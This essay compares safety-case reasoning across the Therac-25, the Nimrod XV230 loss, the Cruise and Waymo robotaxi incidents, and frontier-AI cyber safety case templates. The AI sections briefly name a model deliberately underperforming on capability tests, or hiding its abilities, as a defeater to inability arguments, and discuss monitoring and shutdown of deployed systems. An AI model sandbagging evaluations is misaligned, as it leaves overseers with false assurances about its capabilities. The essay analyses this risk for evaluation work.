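| | Therac-25 | Nimrod XV230 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the analysis | "Computer selects wrong mode" | H73, a fire risk from the hot-air duct |
| False claim | Only hardware faults and random disturbances can cause this | The risk of this is tolerable |
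| Type of claim | A coverage claim about causes | A claim about a listed hazard |
| What was missing | Programming errors | A proper assessment and a way to control the risk |

A longer search for hazards would have done little to address Nimrod's hazard H73, because someone had already identified it. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 left out programming errors, so checking every box in it, however carefully, would not have found one.

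The Nimrod's safety case may also have had a coverage problem. Haddon-Cave says that, with proper care, the team that prepared it would have identified the fire risk from the refuelling equipment, which implies that they did not. If the team that graded the explosion "improbable" considered leaking pipes but not overflowing tanks, its estimate left out the most likely source of fuel. A false claim about a listed hazard can therefore come from an incomplete list of its causes. But a reviewer could have rejected the claim about H73 without finding the missing cause, because BAE Systems had recorded that the assessment was unfinished.

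An engineer who examined the Nimrod's fuel system and hot-air system separately could find each acceptable and miss the danger one posed to the other. Analysts can look for this type of danger compartment by compartment, asking how neighbouring systems could affect one another. Guidance from AAPWG, a British working group on ageing military aircraft, says an aircraft that has been modified or in service for some time will probably need such an analysis for the whole aircraft.

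### Leveson's objection

Leveson objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the author knows from the start what the document is supposed to conclude. Hawkins notes that her criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who wanted safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

The bias can make evidence worthless even if every reported result is true. Suppose a sound brake passes 99.9% of tests and a faulty one passes 90%. A sound brake will pass ten tests in a row about 99% of the time and a faulty one about 35% of the time, so ten passes make it more likely that the brake is sound. But if the engineers blame the test equipment for every failure and test again until they have ten passes, they will almost always get them with either brake, and a reader learns nothing from the result. AECL similarly explained away a failure in Tyler by suggesting an electrical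 fault.

Reviewers can be biased too. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. She is usually thought to prefer a regime in which regulators prescribe particular precautions and check that developers have taken them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) treats both safety-case and prescriptive regimes as ways to decide whether the risk of specific losses is acceptable, but stresses that regimes differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they require.

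Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist on the same mailing list, asked why engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated them. This is one practitioner's experience, but it suggests that the document's format may matter less than the people assessing it.

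The Therac-25 supports that reply, because it shows that people can assume a machine is safe without being asked to write an argument for it. Leveson and Turner describe a fault tree, not a safety case, yet AECL repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. An operator testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

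Another contributor to the mailing list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) was willing to accept that a safety case regime might more often lead people to approve a dangerous system, but questioned whether the reason should be called confirmation bias. The name affects the choice of remedy, because training people to recognise bias would have done little about a company that concealed open hazards or an adviser that did not read the reports.

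Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some criticisms of them, such as the claim that companies write them only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a safety case free of this bias. If Hobbs is right, telling authors to keep an open mind will not be enough to prevent it.

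### Changing the safety case after Nimrod

People draw opposite conclusions from the Nimrod accident about the value of safety cases. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. He described the work on Nimrod's safety case as a "tickbox" exercise, but he also called the safety case the best opportunity to find the design flaws and said that a competent one would have prevented the accident. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says instead that the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, because they had created a culture of safety on paper.

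He proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start with the dangers instead of a conclusion that the aircraft was safe, but a new name would not have revealed that H73 was open. He also wanted the ministry to write them itself, having found that its team had "outsourced its thinking". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles for the new documents: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. A shorter document would make it harder to hide 40% of the hazards only if someone had to state that figure on the first page.

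The conditions in which a safety case is written also matter. While the Nimrod safety case was being prepared, the defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had replaced safety and airworthiness as the top priority. His recommendations therefore also covered leadership, personnel and a culture in which people report problems and ask questions.

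### Independent challenge

Another reply to Leveson is that someone independent should try to find fault with the safety case. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which had no part in designing the aircraft but failed to ask what evidence supported the risk ratings. Independence by itself was therefore not enough. A company that wants useful reviews could require reviewers to record what they read, which claims they tested and what they could not resolve, so that it can tell if a reviewer read nothing.

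By contrast, the Therac-25's manufacturer, AECL, received specific safety recommendations that it did not initially follow. Within about two months of the Hamilton accident, a consultant hired by the clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for such a device in November 1985, and the clinic's lawyer asked for one in January 1986, but AECL did not install it at the time. Gordon Symonds, a government specialist, also recommended that certain dose problems stop a treatment completely, so that operators could not press a key to continue. AECL instead reduced the number of times operators could continue this way from five to three.

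These critics could question the machine's safety without knowing which line of code was wrong, but they could not make AECL act. Changes came after the FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and repeatedly asked AECL for more information and for revisions to its correction plan. AECL revised the plan five times, and the resulting changes included hardware safeguards against software errors. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports a related criticism, that the value of a safety case depends on the surrounding regulatory culture. The Therac-25 illustrates this dependence, because the critics' questions had little effect while AECL was free to ignore them.

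### Looking for reasons to doubt

A third reply is to make the search for problems part of writing the argument. Hawkins asks authors to challenge every step, and other researchers formally include reasons for doubt, called defeaters, in the argument. The Nimrod analysts would have had to write down what could make the "improbable" rating for H73 false, and the rupture on XV227 would have been an obvious entry. The Therac-25 analysts could have started with the sentence that excluded programming errors.

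This search can also become a tickbox exercise, because an author who must supply one doubt about each claim may choose one that is easy to answer. It would be safer for someone else to choose the doubts and decide when the author has answered them. Both accidents suggest that every reviewer should at least ask whether evidence from past use applies to the current system. The Therac-25's software had a long record on other machines, and the Nimrod had a long record with different equipment on board, so neither record applied to the system in use. In the mailing list discussion, the contributor who saw no bias in assessors still criticised a standard for requiring too little of developers who claim that old software is "proven in use".

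### Evidence that the replies work

There is little evidence that any of these measures prevents accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that nobody has established the effectiveness of most other safety activities either, not just safety cases.

Britain created an independent regulator for military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority, as Haddon-Cave had recommended. Its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* reports that audits in the years after the review found safety cases still poorly defined and poorly understood. Too often they contained evidence but no argument connecting it to a claim. The regulator wrote guidance to address the problem, but the audits suggest that safety cases were slow to improve after the rules changed. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors from the British nuclear regulator ONR, also has an appendix on the Nimrod's shortcomings. The appendix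 shows that the lessons spread, but it does not show that inspectors now catch more errors.

The evidence from these accidents is strongest for physical safeguards, which do not depend on anyone's attitude. The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 had related software errors, but only the Therac-25, which lacked the full set of hardware interlocks, injured patients. The machines differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it still shows that a physical safeguard can protect people from a cause that nobody has listed.

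Researchers could test independent challenge and the search for doubts more directly by planting flaws in realistic safety cases, such as an excluded class of causes or an open hazard with a reassuring rating. They could ask some reviewers to judge whether the system is safe and others to find reasons why it might not be. If the first group found 40% of the flaws and the second found 60%, with each reviewer looking for one flaw, researchers would need about 95 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted flaw.

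## Robotaxis: hazards found only after deployment

A self-driving car encounters more situations than its developers can list, so they discover some of its hazards only when it drives on public roads. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the lane of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

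In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed how the car behaved. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), who works on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to draw. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

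### Why the car moved again

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact, and the robotaxi's software sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before that impact. The robotaxi's front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped in under two seconds, but it started moving again after about a twentieth of a second.

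Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. The car moved, and later stopped, because of what its software had wrongly concluded:

| What the software registered | What was true | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| A collision on the side of the car | The front bumper had hit her | Began a pull-over instead of an emergency stop |
| The car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop | It was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge | Drove forward |
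| The wheels were turning out of step, a sign of a malfunction | The pedestrian's body was resisting the car | Stopped after about 20 feet |

The mistake about the side of the impact began with the lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. Just before the collision, the car's bodywork hid most of the pedestrian from them, so they could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software worked out the point of impact from the last recorded positions of nearby objects, so it placed her beside the car.

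The car also kept losing track of her as a person, but Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the pull-over. Cruise's collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Even a perfect pedestrian detector would have led to the same manoeuvre if the software still placed her at the car's side. Koopman objects to the rule itself, because the car had recent data suggesting that it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He thinks it should not have moved without at least getting permission from remote staff.

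They also differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in the lane, which no driver could do without seeing the danger sooner. But the Nissan had hit her in the robotaxi's view 2.1 seconds earlier. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked them only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. Exponent doubts that reacting to the Nissan's collision would have been enough, and it estimates that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But by Exponent's own figures, a computer that started braking at any point in those 2.1 seconds should have stopped in time.

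### What pulling over was meant to prevent

A car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise therefore programmed its cars to move out of active traffic after certain events and reach a "minimal risk condition". This is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash but, despite its name, need not minimize it. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design, but he has no direct evidence of this.

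In STPA, "pull over" is a control action that becomes unsafe when someone is under the car. Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn more generally that behaviour specified as safe in normal conditions may be unsafe in unforeseen situations.

Suppose a safety case lists the hazard "the car stands in a traffic lane after a collision" and shows that pulling over always prevents it. The claim about that hazard is true, yet preventing it is what drags the pedestrian. A coverage claim about the car without the pull-over does not carry over to the car with it, because the safeguard has added a new way to hurt someone. Analysts therefore have to go through the list again after adding a safeguard, and again if the second round adds another:

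| Safeguard | Hazard it addresses | New hazard it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over after a collision | The car stands in traffic | The car drags someone trapped underneath |
| Stay still after hitting a person | The car drags someone | Another vehicle hits the stationary car |
| Move only with a remote operator's permission | The car moves before anyone has checked around it | The operator gives permission wrongly, or a lost connection leaves the car in traffic |

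Koopman's later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation and keeping a safety driver in the car as two ways the dragging could have been avoided. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. A short wait would have given them a chance to keep the car still. But Quinn Emanuel also reports that remote staff called the accident a "minor collision", so a safety case that relied on their permission would need evidence that they give it correctly.

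Whether waiting is safer depends on the road. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a pedestrian is under the car after a collision, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that another vehicle hits the car if it stands still for a minute. Moving at once is safer only if the second crash would do more than 50 times as much harm as dragging someone. On a motorway at night, a second crash would be more likely and more harmful, so moving at once might be safer.

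### Whether Cruise had foreseen a person under the car

The two investigations do not show whether Cruise's hazard analysis included this hazard. Reviewing the company's safety processes was outside their scope. Cruise also redacted much of the part of Exponent's report on its collision rules, including its reasons for choosing where a car could pull over.

The public evidence is mixed. The collision rules ranked crashes by how likely they were to injure someone, and required the car to make an emergency stop after some of them. The designers had therefore considered that pulling over could be the wrong response, but this does not show that they had thought about a person under the car.

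The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of pedestrians, including those under a car. Their question suggests that detection was inadequate, but not necessarily that Cruise had failed to list the hazard, since a company can list a hazard and still rely on a poor sensor to prevent it.

According to Koopman, staff also used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether a car could track a pedestrian through a crash like this one. Few analysts would have predicted the exact sequence of events, but they could have listed the state "the car moves while a person is underneath" and looked for ways to prevent it without foreseeing the Nissan's involvement. Someone could also end up under the car simply by tripping in front of it at a crossing.

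If the hazard was missing from Cruise's list, the coverage claim was false, as it was for the Therac-25, and Cruise would need a wider search for hazards. If the hazard was on the list, the false claim was that the collision rules controlled it, which is closer to what happened with the Nimrod. Cruise would then need better evidence about its safeguards, for example from crash tests with dummies in many positions.

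### Known and unknown scenarios

A crash without a fault is the subject of ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers cars that do what their developers built them to do but are not good enough for the situation. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Low sun hides a traffic light from the camera, and the developers know it |
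| **Unknown** | An unusual vehicle that nobody has considered, which the car handles safely | A situation that nobody has considered, which the car handles dangerously |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can address a known hazardous scenario by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives, and then test the result. They can look for unknown ones by varying simulations at random, driving long distances on real roads and studying the limits of each sensor. They can then address any scenario they find as a known one.

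Under ISO 21448, developers set a criterion for acceptable risk and collect evidence that the car meets it. They do not have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenario remains. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) cites a maximum number of incidents per hour as one example of a criterion in the standard. To show that the risk from unknown scenarios is small, developers therefore rely on a low rate of problems in tests that resemble real driving and a systematic search for conditions that could cause them.

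Miles without an accident, like the Therac-25's hours of use, prove little about rare events. Quinn Emanuel calls the October crash the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. Five million miles without such an injury would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one per 1.7 million miles. Even that bound holds only if the software, roads and weather stay much the same.

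### Monitoring the claims after deployment

UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, puts more emphasis on what happens after deployment. It requires developers to monitor the product in service and update the safety case when they learn something new. It lists topics for them to consider but does not prescribe a level of risk or a number of test miles.

The main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold whose breach means that a claim in the safety case may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish leading indicators, such as how often the software fails to detect an object, from lagging ones, such as injuries and near misses. After a breach, the company should investigate and correct the system or the argument, and it may have to ground the fleet in the meantime.

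For Cruise, a useful claim would have been "after hitting a person, the car does not move until someone has established where that person is". The company could have counted every time a car moved within ten seconds of hitting anything other than a vehicle, with a threshold of zero. Less serious collisions might then have revealed the problem earlier. But someone would first have had to foresee the hazard and write the claim. Counting injuries doesn't require the same foresight, but it gives a warning only after someone has been hurt.

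Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer will at first have too little data to be confident that the indicators will stay within their limits. Their framework bases the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from the road and a good safety culture. One of its three main claims is that the developers deal appropriately with hazards found in operation. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, a company that advises developers of autonomous vehicles and helped write the standard, so they have an interest in an approach that makes deployment possible. But they reject the idea that a developer can set low standards at launch because later updates will fix the bugs.

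Under UL 4600, evidence about unidentified hazards includes a working process for finding and correcting mistakes. This is weaker evidence than a limit on the number of missing hazards, and the process depends on people passing information on. On the night of the Cruise crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that indicated how far the car had moved, and remote staff had seen the car pulling over. Yet an engineer had to work out from technical data that the car had probably dragged the pedestrian, and he told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. Nobody interviewed the remote staff until 10 October.

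### Estimating what a log has not yet recorded

Operating records can also give a rough idea of how much remains unseen. Capture-recapture needs two separate searches, whereas the Good-Turing estimate needs only one record and a count of how often each kind of event appears in it. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The formula is:

chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events recorded

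Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events on the road, and 12 kinds of event appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%. The reasoning is that if a randomly chosen record had come last, it would have been new only if no other record was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 records.

If the fleet grows until it records 100,000 such events a day, even this small percentage means that about 120 of them will be of kinds missing from the original log. The count of 12 is also partly due to chance. A true average anywhere from about 6 to 21 could plausibly have produced it, so a better estimate is a range of 0.06% to 0.21%.

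The method also depends on three assumptions:

- **The mix of events stays the same, and each event is independent of the others.** A log from San Francisco is a poor guide to a snowstorm in Detroit.
- **Analysts sort events consistently.** If they put all 12 one-off events into a single category called "unusual obstacle", no kind appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, although the roads are no safer.
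- **The log records what really happened.** Cruise's software registered a side collision, so an automatic log based on its output could have filed the crash under a familiar kind of event.

The estimate is a poor guide to rare catastrophes because it measures how common unseen events are, not how harmful they are. Suppose one event in a million (0.0001%) kills someone. There is a 99% chance that a log of 10,000 events contains no such event, and the estimate would be about 0.12% with or without this danger. But a fleet with 100,000 events a day would have a death about every ten days.

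Changing the software causes a different problem. A log of obstacles may still be useful after an update, because the update doesn't change what appears in the road. But an update can create a new hazard by making the car respond badly to a familiar obstacle, such as a ladder it used to avoid. The company would have to test the new version on the old events and start a new log of the car's mistakes.

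### From an "edge case" to a recall

Cruise's argument changed over the month after the crash. On 3 October, Cruise wrote in draft talking points for a meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that it had not identified a fault in the car's response. When staff raised the possibility of grounding the fleet, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety record did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

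The company's leaders already knew that the software could move a car with a person under it. As with the Nimrod, a good overall record did not show that this danger was under control.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and the company soon paused driverless operations everywhere. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles. In the recall report, Cruise acknowledged that a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay still, particularly if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said it had developed an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

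This moved the hazard onto the list, but a replay of one crash supports only a claim about that crash. To update the safety case properly, the company would also have to:

1. Describe the hazard broadly enough to include other people and positions, such as a cyclist caught against the side of the car.
2. Look for other commands that could cause it, such as a remote operator's order to move or the car pulling away after picking up a passenger.
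3. Check whether staying still creates dangers of its own, and add those to the list.

In September 2025, a car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped to let children off. Waymo initially said the car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, but it had to revise that account later that year. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

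Waymo's explanation had shifted from what one car could see to a defect in the whole fleet's software. The company still cited a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers have. That could be true even if its cars were worse than most people at stopping for school buses, so the safety case needs a separate claim about school buses.

Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the Austin district said that cars kept passing its stopped buses afterwards. A known hazard can therefore remain uncontrolled after the operator believes it is fixed. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars fail to stop for fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. It would have to restart the count if a later update changed how the cars respond to buses.

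## Arguing that a model cannot enable an attack, and adding the missing hazard list

A moving car can always hurt someone, so a robotaxi company has to argue that its software will prevent injuries. Developers of language models have been able to make a simpler argument, that a model lacks the ability to cause serious harm whatever its users ask it to do. Buhl and colleagues sketched such an inability argument, and a month later *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) developed one in detail for cyberattacks.

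The seven co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a system will not do something. They present the template as a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false.

### From cyber risk to a test score

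The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI. They divide the risk between conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones.

For conventional attacks, the developer argues that the system would not help an attacker even if it had no safeguards. This takes four steps:

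1. List the risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply, and exploits them.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real activity. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. One set tests whether the system can find weaknesses and another tests whether it can exploit them.
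3. Set a threshold for each set of tasks. Here it is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a person with one to three years of professional experience.
4. Show that the system scored no higher than the threshold, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to get its best performance.

Step 2 substitutes the exercises for a real attack, so the developer has to show that a model that fails them would be no use in a real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this with experts' estimates or with experiments on people of known skill, but acknowledge that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motives.

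The system's score also needs to be below the threshold by a margin. Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the tasks and the system solves 10 out of 50. Its score of 20% is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%, so it could be as good as an apprentice. If it solved only 5 of the 50, the upper end would fall to about 22%. That would be reasonable evidence that the system is worse than an apprentice at tasks of this kind, provided the estimate of the apprentices' score was reliable.

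Evaluators cannot test for novel attacks in the same way, because nobody knows what those attacks would look like. Goemans and colleagues instead ask for evidence that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline quickly if necessary. They record two defeaters, that the harm could arrive faster than the developer can respond and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot withdraw a model that it has released for anyone to download.

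In this half of the template, the developer is therefore claiming that it will react in time. That claim depends on its staff and managers as well as on the model, so it is not really an inability argument.

### Six lists and their coverage claims

Goemans and colleagues attach a side claim to each step that divides a claim into parts. Six of these are coverage claims:

| What the author divides | The parts | Coverage claim | Support |
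|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and others | No major type of risk is missing, and the total is acceptable | Outside assessments, or a hazard analysis such as STPA or FMEA |
| Cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks | Every attack is one or the other | None |
| Conventional attacks | Risk models | The chosen risk models are enough | Published research on threats, or outside review |
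| Quality of the tests | Tasks and thresholds | Nothing else about the tests matters | None |
| Ways of running the tests | Automated tests, automated tests with human help, experiments with human users | The chosen ways suit the risk model | Expert input |
| Reasons a score could be too low | Evaluators' lack of effort, deliberate underperformance by the model | There is no other important reason | None |

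Three of the six claims have no supporting evidence. Goemans and colleagues say that the claim about conventional and novel attacks needs no evidence because the two are opposites. But their glossary defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for unknown methods. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has used fits neither definition. The simplest fix is to define "novel" as "not conventional". The coverage claim would then be true by definition, but the developer would have to monitor for a wider range of attacks.

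The argument depends most on the third row. Goemans and colleagues want developers to identify all the unacceptable risk models and evaluate at least the "easiest", those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with anything harder. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that what is harder for people is also harder for the system. A system could be too unreliable for a beginner, who cannot spot its mistakes, and still save an expert weeks of work.

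The template also defines help narrowly. It sorts attackers into seven types by skill, and an attacker gets "uplift" only by reaching the level of a more skilled type. Someone who stays at the same level but can now attack 100 times as many targets gets no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that includes the scale and frequency of attacks, and possibly AI systems that act on their own.

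They also say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases. A developer who followed the template could say exactly which coverage claims lacked support, which is better than publishing test scores and leaving readers to assume they are enough.

### When the model is capable

The template suited the models of 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the level above High in OpenAI's framework. A developer cannot argue that such a model, even without safeguards, would not help attackers.

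The upper part of the template can still be used when a model becomes more capable, because the types of risk stay the same and the safety case still needs to list attackers, methods and targets. The argument under each risk model does change. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives to arguing inability. A developer can argue that the safeguards stop the system from causing the harm, or that the system will behave well even though it could cause the harm.

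However, a developer who relies on safeguards can no longer evaluate only the easiest risk models. If a model cannot enable an easy attack, it probably cannot enable a harder one, but safeguards that stop a beginner may not stop a skilled attacker. An argument based on safeguards therefore needs a longer list of risk models than an inability argument, and a stronger coverage claim.

### Leaving no credible doubt unanswered

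Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, makes unsupported coverage claims hard to ignore. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the cyber template and describes its three stages. The safety case's author first builds a positive case, in which deductive steps and their side claims connect the evidence to the top claim. The author and others then search for defeaters and try to resolve them. Finally, the decision-maker considers whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

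There are three types of defeater:

| Type | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In a trial, beginners who use the model perform as well as apprentices |
| Undermining | The evidence | The evaluators chose tasks that they knew the model did badly |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The tasks are too unlike real computer systems to show what the model could do there |

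An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. If investigation shows that the doubt was mistaken, the claim stands. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or show that any remaining doubt is minor and poses an acceptable risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to continue until they are confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". They call a justification that meets this standard indefeasible. The standard does not require certainty, since people can dismiss a doubt as not credible or accept it as too small to matter. But credibility is a matter of judgment, and a developer with a launch date may dismiss doubts that a regulator would consider credible.

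The method also guards against giving too much weight to evidence that merely agrees with what people already believed. One measure of the evidence's weight is P(C|E) − P(C), where P(C) is the probability that a claim is true before anyone sees the evidence and P(C|E) is the probability afterwards. If a team is 90% sure that a model cannot find software weaknesses and a test raises this to 95%, the test contributes only 5 percentage points, despite the high final figure. A test that moved a sceptical reviewer from 30% to 80% would contribute 50. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for sufficient weight and no procedure for obtaining the probabilities.

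### Confidence that grows as doubts disappear

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, developed a related approach called eliminative argumentation. They list reasons a claim might be false and become more confident in it as they eliminate them. They express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. Three out of four does not mean a 75% probability that the claim is true, because the remaining doubt could be the only one that matters.

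In Assurance 2.0, an author starts with reasons to believe the claim and uses defeaters to test them. Eliminative argumentation gives defeaters a larger role, because confidence is justified by removing them. The difference matters when a developer answers a reviewer's doubt. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the answer should only restore people's earlier confidence or raise it above that level.

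Probability gives a partial answer. Suppose a claim could be false for any one of four named reasons or for some unnamed reason. If each of the five has a 5% chance of being true, and no two can be true together, the claim has a 75% chance of being true. Ruling out one named reason raises this to 75 ÷ 95, or about 79%, and ruling out all four raises it to 75 ÷ 80, or about 94%. Someone who had already allowed for these reasons should therefore become more confident as each is ruled out, but someone who had never thought of a reason would lose confidence on hearing of it and might only get back to the starting point once it is ruled out.

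The remaining 6% comes from the reason nobody named. An author who has eliminated all four doubts still needs to argue that the list of doubts is complete. Eliminative argumentation therefore moves the problem of completeness from hazards to defeaters. That can be useful, because a reviewer who cannot name a missing hazard may still be able to explain why the search for hazards was poor.

### Scoring confidence in the cyber template

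Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later researchers attach probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the argument about novel attacks, which they had expanded for the purpose. The claim they scored is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. They chose these confidence levels for illustration:

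| Supporting claim | Confidence given the evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 90% |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 80% |

The argument also has four side claims. One is that the three activities follow each other without delay, and the others connect each claim to its evidence. Multiplying the three figures in the table gives about 43%, and including the side claims reduces this to 20%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% instead gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues treat as zero confidence.

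To be 95% confident in the seven-day limit, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, by either method. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult, and doubt accumulates further in a full safety case because it has many more parts.

Several of their difficulties have nothing to do with the arithmetic:

- To put a number on the last claim in the table, someone has to predict whether executives would really switch off a profitable product.
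- The three claims may not be independent, since the same team and budget could affect them all.
- Adding a claim can only lower the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an adjustment for this, but its size is a matter of opinion.
- If monitoring might miss a novel attack, the decision-maker has to assess the risk of missing it. Nobody can do this well for an attack that nobody can describe.

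The last of these is the most serious. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot foresee novel attacks, and for the same reason it cannot say how much risk remains if the monitoring is imperfect. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, which would mean showing that people could limit the damage and recover even from an unforeseen attack.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more repeatable way to obtain probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. In place of the experts, they used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They report that on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, this panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities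 more closely matched how often the events happened.

They then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. For seven of them, the panel put the probability that the defeater was justified at between 62% and 73%. These seven included the concerns that developers have reasons not to shut a system down and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The panel gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might deliberately hide its abilities. If the eight were independent, the chance that none was justified would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the safety case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

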